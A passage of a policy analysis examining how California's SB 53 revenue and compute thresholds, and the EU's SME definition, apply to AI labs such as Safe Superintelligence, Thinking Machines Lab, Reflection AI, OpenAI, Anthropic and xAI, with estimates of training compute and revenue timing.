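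He adds that economists generally dislike size thresholds because they impose different costs on firms doing the same thing. One result is that a firm just below the threshold has a reason to stop growing. Chilson's example is a French threshold of 50 employees. The effect is probably weaker at $500 million in revenue, because a lab would have to turn away customers to avoid a cost that, on the assumption above, is 2 per cent of its sales. A lab with no sales is too far below the threshold to be influenced much by it.

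He also objects that a size threshold can favour large companies that hand the regulated work to smaller, exempt ones, which is more relevant to low-revenue labs. A big technology firm could back an independent lab, let it train the model, and later buy access. The affiliate rule would cover this only if the firm controlled the lab. The lab's revenue would include payments for access but not money paid for its shares.

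Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, made much the same criticism. They told the committee that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and cited the working group in support. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* notes that the computer industry association represents some of the large AI companies. Those companies had an obvious interest in the argument, because they would have to pay for duties that smaller rivals escape. That does not make the argument wrong, but in their letter the groups described the bill as if it applied only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and left out the baseline duties on other developers.

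Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in SSI, credited the act with "thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups", but warned that regulating how developers build AI could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies. The revenue threshold addresses much of this concern for labs below it, because their remaining duties are light, although a startup that succeeds will eventually cross it.

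The revenue condition also has a political defence. Chilson sees the exemption as coalition-building by Wiener, and he grants that legislation requires compromise. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had no revenue condition, while SB 53, which had one, became law. The bills differed in many other ways, most of all in how much they required of developers, so nobody can be sure that SB 53 needed the condition to pass. If it did, the realistic alternative may have been a failed bill and no duties for any developer.

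### How the line could change

Chilson advised firms that rely on the exemption to plan as though it will "narrow or vanish" when the politics allow. By December 2026, however, it had spread to New York's amended law and Illinois' SB 315.

The definitions are most likely to change in California, because the state must review them every year. The California Department of Technology invited comments on all three definitions, including "large frontier developer", on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page until 1 June 2026. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly committee expected that the department could look beyond compute and revenue and recommend criteria based on what a model can do.

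The July 2025 draft would have made the revenue test much easier to change, because it let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, so long as the new definition covered "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. A lab with billions in capital could plausibly fit that description, so the Attorney General might have been able to replace revenue with a measure of capital. The legislature removed this power in the same round of amendments that raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

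SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Department of Technology must follow a federal definition as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes. A federal test based on something other than revenue could therefore affect California's definition even if Congress did not override the act. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, whatever the developer's revenue.

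## Training compute, the condition that comes before revenue

It is far from certain that any of the three labs has trained, or begun to train, a model above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. No part of the act applies to a lab that has done neither, and that would not change if California abolished the revenue condition. Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI have published enough about their models for outsiders to estimate whether they have crossed the threshold. SSI has published no such information, so any estimate has to start from its funding.

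### Estimating a run from published figures

The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a small piece of data, such as part of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations needed per parameter for each token. Multiplying the parameter by a number and adding the result to a running total takes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

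Inkling and Beam are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks ("experts") to process each token. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling sends each token to 6 of its 256 experts, plus two shared experts that process every token. Only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, so N is 41 billion. Using all 975 billion would give 2.6 × 10^26 and wrongly classify Inkling as a frontier model.

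A model with 41 billion active parameters would need to train on about 407 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, and about 41 trillion to reach 10^25, the line above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The model card gives neither a token count nor a compute figure, but Thinking Machines Lab said in its launch announcement that it pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. That makes about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, one ninth of California's threshold and roughly 11 per cent above Europe's. The formula is too rough for an 11 per cent gap to be conclusive, but it leaves out some of the work, including attention (the step that relates each token to the others), so Inkling is probably over the European line.

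Beam is smaller. Constantin gives 23 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller American lab's model, which has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Beam's pretraining took about two and a half times as much computing.

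Inkling's successor has 17 billion active parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Its entry in the table is based on the assumption that it trained on as many tokens as Inkling did. It would have needed nearly 22 times that many tokens to reach 10^26 operations in pretraining.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Estimated pretraining compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed for 10^26 FLOP |
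|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 407 trillion |
| Inkling 2 Small | 17 billion | 45 trillion (assumed) | 4.6 × 10^24 | 980 trillion |
| Beam | 23 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 725 trillion |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,280 trillion |

### Adding reinforcement learning

These estimates cover only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict its data. SB 53 also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Both labs have invested heavily in reinforcement learning, so the pretraining figures alone do not show that their models are below the law's compute threshold.

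According to weijinresearch, in *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*, Inkling's reinforcement learning ran to more than 30 million iterations. If an iteration is one attempt at a task, we can estimate a rough upper limit on the computation. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six. If all 30 million attempts had filled Inkling's context window, the million tokens it can handle at once, reinforcement learning would have taken about 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 2.1 × 10^25. For the total to reach 10^26, the average attempt would have needed about nine million tokens. The limit is approximate because attention adds substantial computation on very long texts, but few tasks come anywhere near a million tokens.

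Chip time provides a check on Beam's training compute that does not depend on the formula. Constantin reports that Reflection pretrained the model in under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 of them. That is at most 11.2 million chip-hours. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training, and 40 per cent of the rated speed is a good result for a large run. At that rate, the two stages would total about 4 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26, the chips would have had to run at almost their full rated speed throughout both stages.

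This is not quite a proof, because the chips can run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. But reinforcement learning tends to use chips inefficiently, since a model writes its attempts one token at a time. The pretraining estimate also implies that each chip averaged only about 2.2 × 10^14 useful operations a second over the four weeks, less than a tenth of its rated speed. The true total is probably well below 4 × 10^25. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes Beam as a quick preview trained on relatively modest compute, citing Reflection's technical report.

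Two smaller items could belong in Beam's total. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) reports that Reflection trained a separate safety model from the same pretrained starting point and then merged the two. That work would push Beam over the threshold only if it used more computing than everything else combined. Reflection also used roughly 1.3 billion sandboxes for training and grading, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). Sandboxes are isolated environments where a model can safely run code, usually on ordinary processors. SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so this work could arguably count too, but it would hardly change the total. If each sandbox ran for ten minutes at ten billion operations a second, all of them together would add less than 10^22 operations.

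It is less clear whether the compute condition is wrong to exclude these models. Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling for abilities that might let it escape human control and found it "materially below frontier capabilities". If the lab is right, the condition correctly excluded Inkling. Inkling 2 Small, which has less than half of Inkling's active parameters, is a harder case. The lab reports that it solved an average of 54.25 out of 69 problems in writing fast code for chips, against 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One test run by the developer is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model trained with well below 10^26 operations can come fairly close to the frontier on some tasks.

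### What Safe Superintelligence could afford

SSI has disclosed neither a model nor a token count, so the formula can't be applied. The alternative is to estimate how many operations a given sum of money could buy. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 10^15 operations a second, and 4 × 10^14 is a reasonable guess at what the chip achieves in a large training run. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. About 16,000 chips could complete the run in six months.

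Both assumptions could easily be wrong. A very efficient run at 5 × 10^14 operations a second and $1.50 an hour would cost about $83 million, close to Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million. A run at half that speed and twice the hourly price would cost about $330 million.

In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the American AI startup Magic says it spent about $0.5 million on a run with half the pretraining compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about $4 million on a run ten times larger than the first. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, so at Magic's prices a run of 10^26 operations would cost between $250 million and $320 million. Magic used GB200 chips, which are newer than the H100 and ought to be cheaper per operation, so the upper half of the range may be more realistic. None of these figures includes staff, experiments or failed runs.

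SSI had raised about $3 billion before Nvidia's investment in July 2026, enough to pay for nine such runs at the highest price or 21 at $140 million. The lower reports of its total funding put it at $7 billion, enough for 21 runs at the highest price or about 50 at $140 million. So cost alone would not have kept SSI below the threshold.

But the other two labs show that having enough money for such a run doesn't prove a lab has done one. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025, enough for about 14 runs at $140 million each, but pretrained Inkling with computing worth about $15 million at the same rate. Reflection also raised $2 billion that year, and Beam's pretraining works out at about $5 million. SSI may have spent its money on hundreds of small experiments, or left much of it unspent.

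The timing of Nvidia's investment is another reason for doubt, because most of the tenfold increase in computing that SSI expected from it may not have arrived by December 2026. If Nvidia invested $5 billion, as the press reported, and that pays for one year at the higher level, SSI's earlier computing would have cost around $500 million a year. A lab with that budget could have done a training run above 10^26 operations, but only by committing a large share of its computing to a single model.

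SSI may also not need such a large training run. Magic claims to match the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer training operations. This is Magic's own claim, and it is about how well the model predicts text, not how dangerous it is. But if a lab working in secret found a similar improvement, it could build a very capable model that SB 53 would not cover at all.

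### A run that has only begun

A developer can meet the compute condition before it finishes training a model. SB 53 covers anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. A lab that starts a run it expects to take 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day, perhaps months before it passes that threshold.

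Because the clause counts the compute a lab intends to use, it can cover the lab early, but it is also hard to apply. If a lab plans a run of 6 × 10^25 and later decides to extend the reinforcement learning, it presumably becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision. If it plans 2 × 10^26 and gives up after a month, the wording does not clearly settle whether it remains one. Labs also run small trials before a big run, and the act does not specify whether a trial counts as the start.

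Reflection may already meet the compute condition. Mynavi News reported in October 2026 that the lab had begun training Beam's successor, and FutureSearch cites a report in The Information that a larger model is due in early 2027. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,500 GB300 chips could reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 110 days. At the much slower pace implied by the estimate of Beam's pretraining, they would take nearly 500 days. Reflection has booked GB300 capacity until 2029 and may be able to use more chips than it did for Beam. If it planned for the successor to exceed the threshold, it was a frontier developer by the time it released Beam, even though Beam itself was far below the threshold.

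Thinking Machines Lab also intends to use more computing for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to weijinresearch. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* reports that in March 2026 the lab agreed with Nvidia to deploy a gigawatt of computing capacity using Vera Rubin chips, the generation after the GB300. If each chip needs 2.5 kilowatts including cooling and networking, a tenth of that capacity would power 40,000 chips. Even at the speed assumed for the GB300, those chips would pass 10^26 operations in about a month, though the lab has not announced such a run.

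Outsiders have few ways to find out how much compute a lab has used, or plans to use, to train a model. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, but they must still rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. While a run is under way, the company renting out the chips can confirm how much compute the lab is using, but it may not be able to tell one enormous run from a hundred experiments, and it cannot see what the lab plans to do next. The best evidence of a lab's intentions is in its training plans and budgets, which are available to employees but not to the public.

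### Which condition excludes each lab

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is almost certainly below the compute threshold, and its Inkling 2 Small very probably is too, so the act doesn't cover the lab at all unless it has begun training a much larger model. Even then, its low sales would keep it out of the upper tier in 2026 and almost certainly in 2027.

Judged on Beam alone, Reflection is excluded because it used too little training compute. Its revenue is unknown and seems very unlikely to exceed $500 million, but even if it did, the lab would still be excluded while its training compute remained below 10^26 operations. Nobody outside the lab can say whether Beam's successor has passed that threshold.

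SSI, by contrast, has no known revenue, so it cannot be a large frontier developer, and it is unknown whether it is a frontier developer at all. It is the only one of the three labs that the revenue condition might have been keeping out of the upper tier for some time.

Based on the models they had released, removing the revenue condition in December 2026 would therefore have changed nothing for Thinking Machines Lab or Reflection. It would matter as soon as either began a training run above 10^26 operations. Reflection may be the first, since it is already training a successor model.

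## How far revenue lagged behind capability at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have longer records than Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, which are too young to show how long a revenue test can keep a capable developer in the lower tier. If California's $500 million condition had always existed, OpenAI would have met it on 1 January 2024, nine and a half months after it released GPT-4. Anthropic would have met it on 1 January 2026, more than seven months after it released Claude Opus 4. xAI's lag depends on whether the sales of Elon Musk's other companies would have counted. They probably would have, in which case there was no lag.

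### OpenAI and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so the relevant revenue is from 2022. Fortune reported in January 2023 that the company expected 2022 revenue of just under $30 million and a loss of about $545 million. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022 and was free at first. OpenAI therefore built the leading model of its day with annual revenue of about 6 per cent of the threshold.

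Two press reports allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's 2023 revenue. The New York Times reported that monthly sales reached $300 million in August 2024, 18 times their level at the start of 2023, so sales in January 2023 were about $17 million. The Information reported an annual run rate of $1.6 billion for December 2023, or $133 million a month. If sales grew by the same percentage each month, the year's total was about $690 million. If they grew by the same dollar amount, it was about $900 million. Both totals are over the threshold, so OpenAI would have entered the upper tier at the start of 2024.

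The lag is longer if it is measured from the end of training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about 16 months before the revenue condition would have applied. From that August, its staff could use the model and a thief could have stolen it, although the public had not yet seen it.

GPT-4 was also below SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold, so no part of the California act would have applied to OpenAI because of that model, whatever the company's sales. OpenAI probably first passed the threshold with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Its 2023 sales were already high enough to put it in the upper tier throughout 2024, so the revenue condition as written would probably never have exempted OpenAI from any of the act's requirements.

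That test of the revenue condition is slightly unfair, because a legislature writing in 2022 would presumably have chosen a lower compute threshold. Even 10^25 operations, about 32 times the total for GPT-3, would have looked enormous then. Under that threshold, GPT-4 would have made OpenAI a frontier developer, but its low revenue would have exempted it from the heavier duties.

### Anthropic and its models of 2025

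Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Anthropic was below the $500 million threshold throughout 2025 because the test uses the previous year's revenue, which was $114 million too low. Its 2025 revenue was about nine times the threshold.

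An outsider without access to Anthropic's accounts could easily have misjudged whether it met the revenue threshold. Its run rate rose from about $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion at the end of that year, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026). Monthly sales therefore rose from $7.25 million to about $83 million. If they grew by the same percentage each month, roughly 25 per cent, revenue for the year would be about $390 million, which is very close to the true figure. If they grew by the same dollar amount each month, it would be about $543 million, which would have made Anthropic a large frontier developer in 2025.

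The word "gross" leaves a little doubt about the published number. Anthropic made 32 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or about $124 million, through cloud companies' marketplaces. If it recorded those sales after the marketplaces took their cut, its gross revenue was higher. But to bring the total to $500 million, the cut would have had to be $114 million, nearly as much as Anthropic received from those sales.

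Every model Anthropic released in 2025 therefore came from a firm below the revenue threshold, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Claude Opus 4 in May, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The clearest example is Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards against theft of the model's weights and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but it could no longer rule that out. Anthropic's own tests had raised the kind of danger that SB 53 addresses, even though the firm counted as small based on its revenue for the preceding year.

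It is unclear whether the rest of SB 53 would have applied. Anthropic told the business-school professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10^26 operations to train and that later models would be much bigger. Anthropic has not published a compute figure for Opus 4. If Opus 4 was also under the compute threshold, the act would have missed it regardless of Anthropic's revenue.

Anthropic's place in the lower tier had little to do with a lack of money. It spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That implies it spent about $2.4 billion in 2024, or six dollars for every dollar of sales.

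### xAI and its founder's other companies

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July. Epoch AI's estimates are roughly 4 to 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Both are well over California's compute threshold, so here revenue alone decides the tier.

xAI's own revenue for 2024 is not public. The company opened its paid service for developers only late that year, so its sales were probably far below $500 million. Later accounts are little help, because SpaceX, which bought xAI on 2 February 2026, reports the lab and the social network X as a single AI segment. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) gives that segment's revenue as $3.2 billion in 2025. X's advertising brought in $1.8 billion of it, according to Social Media Today's *SpaceX filing provides insight into X, Grok and xAI* (2026). The remaining $1.4 billion includes subscriptions to X as well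 as to Grok, so xAI on its own could have been on either side of the line even in 2025.

The affiliates rule changes the answer completely, because Musk led X and SpaceX as well as xAI. xAI bought X on 28 March 2025, between the two Grok releases. Three readings of the rule give three different dates:

- If Musk already controlled X, SpaceX and xAI before the purchase, they were affiliates from the start, and xAI was in the upper tier when it released Grok 3.
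- If X became an affiliate only on the day of the purchase, and its 2024 sales counted from then on, xAI entered the upper tier less than six weeks after Grok 3 and more than three months before Grok 4.
- If X's sales counted only from the day of the purchase, xAI entered the upper tier on 1 January 2026, more than ten months after Grok 3 and nearly six after Grok 4.

The evidence favours the earliest date. Development Corporate's *The Common Control Troika* (2026), a hostile analysis of SpaceX's share-offering documents, explains that SpaceX accounted for both mergers as transfers between companies under common control. SpaceX therefore restated its accounts back to 2023 as if the three companies had always been one. Control may not mean exactly the same thing in accounting as in SB 53, but the two ideas are close.

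On that basis, xAI and its affiliates had $14 billion in revenue in 2024, 28 times the threshold. More than half came from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The rule would have put xAI in the upper tier mainly because of Starlink's broadband revenue, although that tier seems right given the size of Grok 3.

Anthropic had no such owner. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in it, and either company's sales would have put it over the threshold if that company controlled it. The planned share structure suggests that neither does. Anthropic describes a class of shares without ordinary votes, held mainly by "strategic business partners", while a single share gives its founders' company 50.1 per cent of the general vote. So in the spring of 2025, a revenue test with an affiliates rule would have left out Anthropic while covering a competitor with similar products.

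### How much of the lag came from the calendar

The table applies the revenue condition alone and leaves out the compute condition. The last column runs from each model's release.

| Model | Release date | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Developer's revenue in the preceding year | Covered at release? | Months until covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Just under $30 million (reported forecast) | No | 9.6 |
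| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Below 10^26 | $386 million | No | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Not published | $386 million | No | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Not published | $386 million | No | 1.2 |
| Grok 3, xAI alone | 17 February 2025 | 4 to 5 × 10^26 | Not public; probably far below $500 million | Probably not | At least 10.4 if not |
| Grok 3, with affiliates | 17 February 2025 | 4 to 5 × 10^26 | $14 billion | Yes | 0 |
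| Grok 4, xAI alone | 9 July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Not public; probably far below $500 million | Probably not | At least 5.8 if not |
| Grok 4, with affiliates | 9 July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $14 billion | Yes | 0 |

Each lag can come from the time a developer takes to reach $500 million in revenue and from the rule that it then stays in the lower tier until the following January. At OpenAI, most of the delay was the time taken to reach $500 million. Under the two growth patterns above, its 2023 revenue passed that mark between late September and mid-November, six to eight months after GPT-4's release. The wait for the new year added between one and a half and just over three months.

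Anthropic's entire delay in qualifying after Opus 4 came from the use of the previous calendar year's revenue. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives revenue of $1.163 billion for the first half of 2025 and $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that the second-quarter figure was 1,368 per cent higher than a year before. Dividing $11.56 billion by 14.68 gives about $787 million for the second quarter of 2025, which leaves about $376 million for the first. Anthropic therefore needed about $124 million after March to reach $500 million for the year, and at the second quarter's average pace it probably got there in April. When it released Opus 4 in May, it had already sold enough in 2025 to qualify, but the condition still depended on its 2024 revenue.

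A legislature could remove much of this delay by using revenue from the latest twelve months instead of the preceding calendar year. Anthropic's run rates suggest that it sold about $28 million in the first quarter of 2024. Subtracting that from its 2024 revenue of $386 million and adding $376 million for the first quarter of 2025 gives about $734 million for the twelve months to the end of March 2025. A rolling test would therefore have put Anthropic in the upper tier before it released Opus 4, even allowing some weeks to close the books. But a lab near the threshold would have to check its status every month, and could move in and out of the tier during a year.

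A rolling test would also cover a lab whose sales are split across two calendar years. Suppose a lab sells $80 million a month from July 2027 to June 2028, then withdraws its product to concentrate on research. It earns $960 million in twelve months but only $480 million in each calendar year, so it never becomes a large frontier developer under SB 53.

### How far the three cases generalise

Three companies are a small sample, and xAI's result mostly reflects Musk's holdings. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the lag from a notable model to coverage was between seven and ten months, but even this range depends on release dates. With the same sales, Anthropic's lag would have been almost a year if it had finished Opus 4 in early January, and a few days if it had finished in late December.

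Both companies also sold access to their models from an early stage and then succeeded on a scale that few businesses have. A lab that trained a strong model and never found customers would have no end date in the table. Inflection AI nearly became such a lab. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and that November announced a model trained with about 10^25 operations, half the estimate for GPT-4. Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. If that payment counted as gross revenue for 2024, Inflection would have passed the $500 million test in January 2025, nine months after losing most of the people who built the model.

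A defender of the revenue condition can fairly reply that the lags at OpenAI and Anthropic were short, because customers pay for capable models and their developers' revenue soon rises above the threshold. Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated by Gulf News (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or more than $500 million every three days. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day Anthropic's 2025 revenue began to count, so the act never exempted Anthropic because of its sales.

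The reply is a good one for labs like these, though seven months was long enough for Anthropic to release several models newer than Opus 4. The lag also did less harm than it might have, because Anthropic had published its own safety framework in 2023 and applied it to Opus 4. No law required this, so another lab in the same position could have published nothing.

The reply fails for a lab that does not intend to sell its models. Revenue followed capability at OpenAI and Anthropic because both offered their models to paying customers, and investors had covered most of the cost long before those customers arrived. Anthropic's total revenue from 2023 through 2025 was $5 billion, less than it spent on computing in 2025 alone. If investors are willing to pay those bills, a lab can keep going without any customers, and its revenue then does not indicate how capable its models are.

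Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing before it builds superintelligence. If it kept to that plan, made its first sales in 2028 and then grew as Anthropic did from 2023, it would sell $41 million in 2028, $386 million in 2029 and $4.59 billion in 2030. It would enter the upper tier in January 2031, three years after its first sales and even longer after it trained the model. A lab that had built superintelligence would presumably increase its sales much faster, but it still could not enter the upper tier before January 2029.

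## Headcount, turnover and balance sheet in the European Union's definition of a small firm

Unlike the American revenue tests, the European Union's definition of a small firm includes a limit on the balance sheet total. A lab with billions in the bank and nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence (SSI), exceeds this limit many times over but still counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), because the definition lets a company exceed the limit if its sales are low.

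The definition of a small firm matters less in the EU than it would in California. The EU's AI Act gives SMEs simpler paperwork and lower fines, but its duties on the most powerful general-purpose models depend on the model and apply to developers of any size.

### A limit that a rich company may exceed

The European Union's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as a firm with fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet total of up to €43 million. Turnover is income from sales, excluding value added tax. The balance sheet total is the value of everything the company owns at the end of its accounting year, including cash.

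The Commission treats headcount as the main criterion and the two financial limits as a necessary addition. It combined turnover with the balance sheet, which "reflects the overall wealth of a business", because traders and distributors naturally have higher turnover than manufacturers. A company can exceed either limit but not both. A wholesaler with €80 million in sales can therefore qualify if its balance sheet is small enough, as can a manufacturer with an expensive factory if its sales are modest.

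The drafters presumably did not anticipate a company with no sales and billions in cash. SSI had more than 50 staff in August 2026 and has no known turnover, so it qualifies however much money it holds. If a company had to stay below both financial limits, SSI's first funding round would have disqualified it. The $1 billion it raised in September 2024 was about 20 times the balance sheet limit, assuming $1.15 to the euro here and below.

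The balance sheet would be an imperfect test even by itself, because it counts money a lab has not yet spent. A lab that spends $1 billion renting chips has $1 billion less in assets afterwards, while a lab that buys chips keeps them on its balance sheet and writes down their value over several years. A lab that rented all its computing could therefore fall below the €43 million limit just after spending the last of its cash on its most capable model.

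### The two-year rule

A company that grows past the limits keeps its SME status until it has exceeded them in two consecutive accounting periods. A company that shrinks must likewise stay within the limits for two consecutive periods to regain the status. A new company without approved accounts uses a good-faith estimate made during the year.

This rule could matter for Thinking Machines Lab. If its monthly sales rose evenly through 2026, its turnover for the year would be about $69 million (€60 million), which is over the limit. Its balance sheet is almost certainly over the limit too. But 2026 would be its first year above both limits, so it would remain an SME until its 2027 accounts closed, provided it had fewer than 250 staff. Its total headcount is not public.

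Reflection AI's headcount and revenue are not public. It is an SME if it has fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover, both of which seem likely for a lab that released its first model in October 2026. Revenue from its agreement with South Korea could eventually take it over the turnover limit. Its $7.3 billion in compute contracts does not directly affect whether it qualifies, because renting compute does not add to turnover and usually does not add assets to the balance sheet.

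Two years is a long delay in this industry. Anthropic's turnover was about €36 million in 2023 and €340 million in 2024. If it averaged fewer than 250 staff in 2023 and no investor's figures counted towards its own, it would have remained an SME until its 2025 accounts closed. It earned $4.59 billion in 2025 and already had more than 1,000 employees when the year began.

### Whether Nvidia's stakes could change the result

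The definition also accounts for firms that look small by their own figures but are backed by a larger company. If another company holds 25 per cent or more of a firm's capital or voting rights, the two are "partner enterprises", and the firm must add the same percentage of its partner's staff, turnover and assets to its own. If the other company holds a majority of the votes or otherwise controls the firm, they are "linked enterprises", and the firm must add all of the other company's figures.

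Nvidia has more than 30,000 employees, so a lab would lose its SME status as soon as Nvidia became a partner. A 25 per cent stake would add more than 7,500 people to the lab's headcount, but a 24.9 per cent stake would add none. This rule is stricter than the one in California's SB 53, which counts an investor's revenue only if the investor controls the lab.

Even so, Nvidia's stake in SSI is probably below 25 per cent. The reported $5 billion would have bought 25 per cent only if SSI's post-money valuation was $20 billion or less, and investors valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025. If the pre-money valuation was $32 billion, Nvidia received about 13.5 per cent. Even if Nvidia had also provided all of the roughly $2 billion that SSI raised in early 2025, it would hold about 19 per cent.

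Buying half of a $5 billion round in Thinking Machines Lab on the reported terms would give Nvidia a little under 6 per cent of the company, on top of whatever it bought in 2025. Nvidia bought about 10 per cent of Reflection if its entire $800 million investment was part of the 2025 round, which valued the company at $8 billion.

If Nvidia's reported talks with Reflection end in an outright purchase, the companies would become linked enterprises, and all of Nvidia's staff and sales would be added to Reflection's. The two-year rule might not delay the change, since it seems designed for ordinary growth rather than a new owner. If Nvidia instead only hired Reflection's staff and licensed its technology, the remaining company would have an even lower headcount.

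The 25 per cent limit applies to each investor, together with any companies linked to it. Four unconnected chipmakers could therefore own 24 per cent each without any of their figures counting towards the lab's.

The definition treats venture capital companies more leniently than chipmakers. They can hold 25 per cent or more of a firm without becoming partners, as long as they are not linked to it, because the Commission wanted to encourage investment in new businesses. The same exception covers universities and institutional investors, such as pension funds. A venture firm such as Accel or Andreessen Horowitz could own 40 per cent of a lab without affecting its SME status. Nvidia seems unlikely to qualify directly, because its main business is selling chips.

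The EU's rule on common owners is narrower than California's. It links companies controlled by the same person only if they operate at least partly in the same market or in markets directly upstream or downstream of each other. Starlink's revenue would have helped put xAI in SB 53's upper tier, but it might not have counted under the EU definition, because satellite broadband and AI models are arguably neither the same market nor neighbouring ones.

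### Mistral, a European lab that outgrew the limits

Three French researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023, and it began in much the same position as SSI. Within a few months, it raised €105 million, well over twice the balance sheet limit, when it had only a handful of staff and no product. It still qualified as an SME because it had no turnover.

In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-manufacturing machines, provided €1.3 billion of this and received about 11 per cent of the shares, too few to make ASML a partner enterprise under the EU definition. Mistral had around 350 staff at the time, according to press reports. Its annualised revenue reportedly rose from $20 million in early 2025 to more than $400 million a year later.

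Those two run rates imply a 2025 turnover of about €110 million if sales grew by the same percentage each month, and about €180 million if they grew by the same amount each month. Either figure is over the limit, but Mistral was almost certainly below it in 2024, so 2025 was its first year over and 2026 will be its second. If the reports are right and its accounting year ends in December, Mistral, one of Europe's most valuable AI companies, was still an SME on 4 December 2026.

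When Mistral stops being an SME, it could become either a large company or a small mid-cap enterprise, which is a newer category. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) defines a small mid-cap as a company that is not an SME, has fewer than 750 staff, and has either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet total of up to €129 million. The Council of the EU noted that these limits are three times those for SMEs. The same two-year rule applies. If Mistral's turnover was €110 million in 2025, it could arguably be a small mid-cap throughout 2027. If its turnover was €180 million, it would have exceeded the limits two years running and would go straight from SME to large company.

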